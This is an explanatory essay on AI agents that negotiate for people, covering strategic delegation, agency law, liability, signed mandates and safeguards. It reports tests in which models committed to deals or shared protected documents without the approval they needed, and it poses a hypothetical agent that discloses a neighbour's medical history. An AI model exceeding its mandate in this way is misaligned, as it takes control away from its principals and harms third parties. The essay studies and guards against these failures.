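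Suppose two neighbours have $100 to divide, and each can send either a flexible agent or a tough one that insists on $75. Two flexible agents split the money equally. A tough agent gets $75 from a flexible one, and two tough agents get nothing. If neither neighbour can tell what the other will send, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to choose a tough agent half the time. A quarter of the talks then fail, and each neighbour averages $37.50, compared with $50 if both had sent flexible agents.

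One line of instructions is enough to make a software agent negotiate toughly, and the agent feels no embarrassment. But toughness helps only if the other side believes the agent can't give way. If the principal can rewrite the instructions at any moment, the other side may wait for that to happen.

Experiments give the theory mixed support. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) describes one study in which people behaved more fairly through agents than when they dealt with each other directly. In another study, on trading, people designed agents that behaved more like the rational players of game theory than like people bargaining in person, who are fairer. The second result fits the theory better. The paper itself found that delegation promoted cooperation in a different kind of game, where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared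 loss. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, also reports mixed evidence, including studies in which delegation increased selfishness and cheating.

The fairer behaviour could arise because people writing instructions in advance think about what rule would be fair, whereas people in the middle of an argument react to the last offer. This effect would matter less in a market where everyone expects hard bargaining. Aggressive instructions also made little difference to prices in Project Deal, so people may have less to gain from tough agents than the theory assumes.

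Agents can also make the people they face behave worse. March's review of more than 90 experiments found that people tend to act more selfishly when computer players are present. Another study found that people cheated about three times as often when dealing with an agent as with a person.

A protocol could weaken the incentive to send a tough agent by returning every deadlock to the principals. But this takes up their time and removes a protection for people who delegate because they find it hard to resist pressure. For example, a tenant who always gives in to her landlord may have good reason to want an agent that can't give in.

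### When does an agent's promise bind its principal?

The law has long had rules for human agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of US law by the American Law Institute, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has *actual authority* to do what it reasonably believes its principal wants, given what the principal has said or done. It has *apparent authority* when the principal's words or conduct lead the other side to reasonably believe that the agent is authorized to act.

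Suppose a café owner tells her buying agent to spend no more than $800 on a fridge, but has told suppliers that the agent buys all her equipment. The agent agrees to pay $950. It had no actual authority to exceed $800, but the supplier had good reason to think it did, so the owner probably has to pay. If she had told suppliers nothing, she could normally refuse, or she could *ratify* the deal, which means approving it afterwards with knowledge of the important facts. Keeping and using the fridge once she knows the price might count as ratification.

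A human agent also owes the principal *loyalty*. The agent must act for her benefit, and may not take a secret commission from the supplier or work for both sides without their consent. An agent who breaks these rules may have to pay damages.

Software fits this framework badly. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that an agency relationship requires both sides to consent, which a program can't do. Under the Restatement, computer programs are tools of the people who use them. A program has no money to pay damages and no career to lose. It is also hard to say what a program "reasonably believed", because its behaviour may change when someone rephrases the same instruction.

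Loyalty is also a difficulty because the buyer's and seller's agents may run on the same company's model, as they did in Project Deal. It can also be unclear whether someone has ratified a deal, meaning approved it after the fact. A café owner who never reads her agent's messages may use the fridge it bought for months without knowing that it also agreed to a service contract on her behalf.

### Who may be liable?

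Suppose a residents' association uses an agent to bargain over a street, and the agent reveals a neighbour's medical history to win a parking space. Under Gabison and Xian's analysis of US law, the neighbour might have a claim against several parties.

The association could be liable for choosing an unsuitable agent (*negligent selection*) or failing to watch it (*negligent supervision*). If a court treated the agent like an employee under the association's control, the association might also be liable for the agent's conduct even if it had been careful itself (*vicarious liability*).

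The agent's provider could also be liable. If a court treats the agent as a defective product, the provider may have to pay even if it was careful. If the court treats the agent as a service, the victim would usually have to show that the provider was careless. A platform that connects agents might share the liability if it controls what they do, although Gabison and Xian expect this to be rare. When several agents contribute to a harm and a court can't separate their effects, the victim may be able to claim the full amount from any one of the responsible parties.

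Providers can usually fix a defect more cheaply than users can, which is a good argument for holding them liable. But they can't foresee every use, and may be unwilling to accept a risk they can't measure. Gabison and Xian recommend contracts that divide the risk between providers and users. This might work between two large firms, but a residents' association will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms. Gabison and Xian also rely partly on hypothetical cases and deal mainly with harm to outsiders. The café owner who overpaid for a fridge bears the loss herself, and may find it harder to recover than an outsider would.

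### Signed mandates

Letting the other side check an agent's mandate would remove some of the uncertainty about its authority. In October, the Financial Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* that Anthropic was consulting law firms about agents that haggle over prices, settle disputes with customer service or ask for a higher salary. According to NDTV Profit's summary, Anthropic wants to know how lawyers represent their clients while respecting a fair outcome. It is also considering how often an agent should consult its principal, and how to judge other agents' reliability without growing ever more suspicious of them.

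One idea is a digitally signed document that confirms the user's instructions and aims, and the rules the agent must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares it to a power of attorney. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. In April, it had written that policy and legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet".

A signed mandate would be evidence of actual authority and would show the supplier where apparent authority ends. But if it included the café owner's limit of $800, the supplier would have little reason to accept less. A mandate could also encourage strategic delegation by proving to the other side that an agent can't give way.

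Splitting the mandate would therefore be better. The public part could state that the agent may buy kitchen equipment until 30 June. A trusted service could hold the price limit and confirm or reject only the final deal. The service would have to restrict the number of checks, because a supplier who could keep submitting prices would soon find the limit.

Principals also need a way to change their mandates. In some of Liu's tests, the principal tightened the limit during the talks, and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. A service that checks every agreement against the latest limit would catch these, but it wouldn't help when a principal changes her mind without telling anyone.

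An agent can use the test for preference questions to decide when to check with its principal. If there is a 10% chance that a deal would leave the café owner $500 worse off, asking her is worth up to $50, provided she would spot the problem. That justifies a five-minute interruption, but the possible loss on a box of napkins would not.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

The evidence for the main safeguards is uneven.

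| Safeguard | Main drawback | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before commitment | Takes up people's attention | Liu's simulations, with a principal who always answers |
| Spending or issue limits | Can block a better package | Liu's test of a program that checks binding steps, on one model |
| Readable records | Take time to read and expose private information | Researchers have used them to find failures, but not to show that they prevent any |
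| Certification | Needs repeating when a model changes | A proposal |
| Equal access to strong models | Someone has to pay | Project Deal measured the effect of unequal models, not of a remedy |
| A seat for absent parties | Someone has to choose the representative | Simulations of absent voters |

Asking the principal for approval is the most direct way to prevent an unwanted deal. This was easier in Liu's tests than it is in practice, because asking took a single turn and the principal's answer was always consistent with the mandate. Even so, models agreed to deals or shared protected documents without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations.

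Waiting for human approval slows agents down. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that waiting for human input causes 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic. If an agent proposes 40 deals a week and each takes three minutes to check, its principal will spend two hours on them and may stop reading carefully. If the agent asked about only the five most doubtful deals, checking them would take 15 minutes. Approval also comes too late if the agent has already revealed the worst terms its principal would accept.

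People may want to stay involved even when it makes them worse off by a narrow measure. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares agents that advise or coach people with agents that negotiate for them. It suggests that users accept the extra work of using an adviser because they want to keep control, although full delegation may produce larger total gains. One reason it gives is that people sacrifice some of the total for a more equal result. But if people make that choice knowingly, an agent that reverses it isn't representing them better.

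Fixed limits need less attention. A program can reject any purchase above $800 or any contract that allows morning road closures, even if the agent has been persuaded to accept it. But an $800 limit would also block an $820 fridge with five years of free repairs. Limits on single deals also miss small errors that add up. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* notes that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers they could never deal with individually, which multiplies mistakes as well as gains. An agent that overpays 5,000 suppliers by $2 each loses $10,000 without breaking the limit on any one contract, so the firm also needs to check averages and totals.

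Records make such checks possible and could help a court decide whether someone took reasonable care, but few people will read them in full. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. That figure covers all kinds of work, but negotiations can also generate a lot of text. A short record of the final terms, the concessions and any private information the agent disclosed would be more useful than a complete transcript, as long as the full version remained available for disputes.

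Certification would move some of the checking to experts. According to Realtid, Anthropic's report on Project Swap notes that US stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The report suggests that agents may need similar requirements, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

That second test would have to be longer than Project Swap's ranking of ten books. Ten books make 45 pairs, and if an agent had to match the owner's ranking on at least 28 of them, one that ranked the books at random would pass about 19% of the time. A certificate from an exam in general conduct would give some evidence of a model's habits but couldn't guarantee any particular deal, since even the best model in Liu's tests breached a duty in 18% of its agreements.

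Equal access matters because a stronger model can get its principal a better price. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that agents could bring expert negotiation to people who can't afford it, or widen the gap if the best agents go mainly to the rich. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a fair way for agents to divide resources. For example, each resident's agent could get the same number of tokens to bid for parking hours. This would stop richer residents from outspending the others, but a stronger agent could still use its tokens better.

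A city could give groups equal access by guaranteeing each one a model of similar strength and letting them choose different models. In Yao and colleagues' games with the most conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini earned 80% of the best joint total when paired with each other. Two copies of Claude earned 64%, and two copies of GPT-5 mini earned 68%. The advantage of mixing models shrank when the agents' goals were more compatible.
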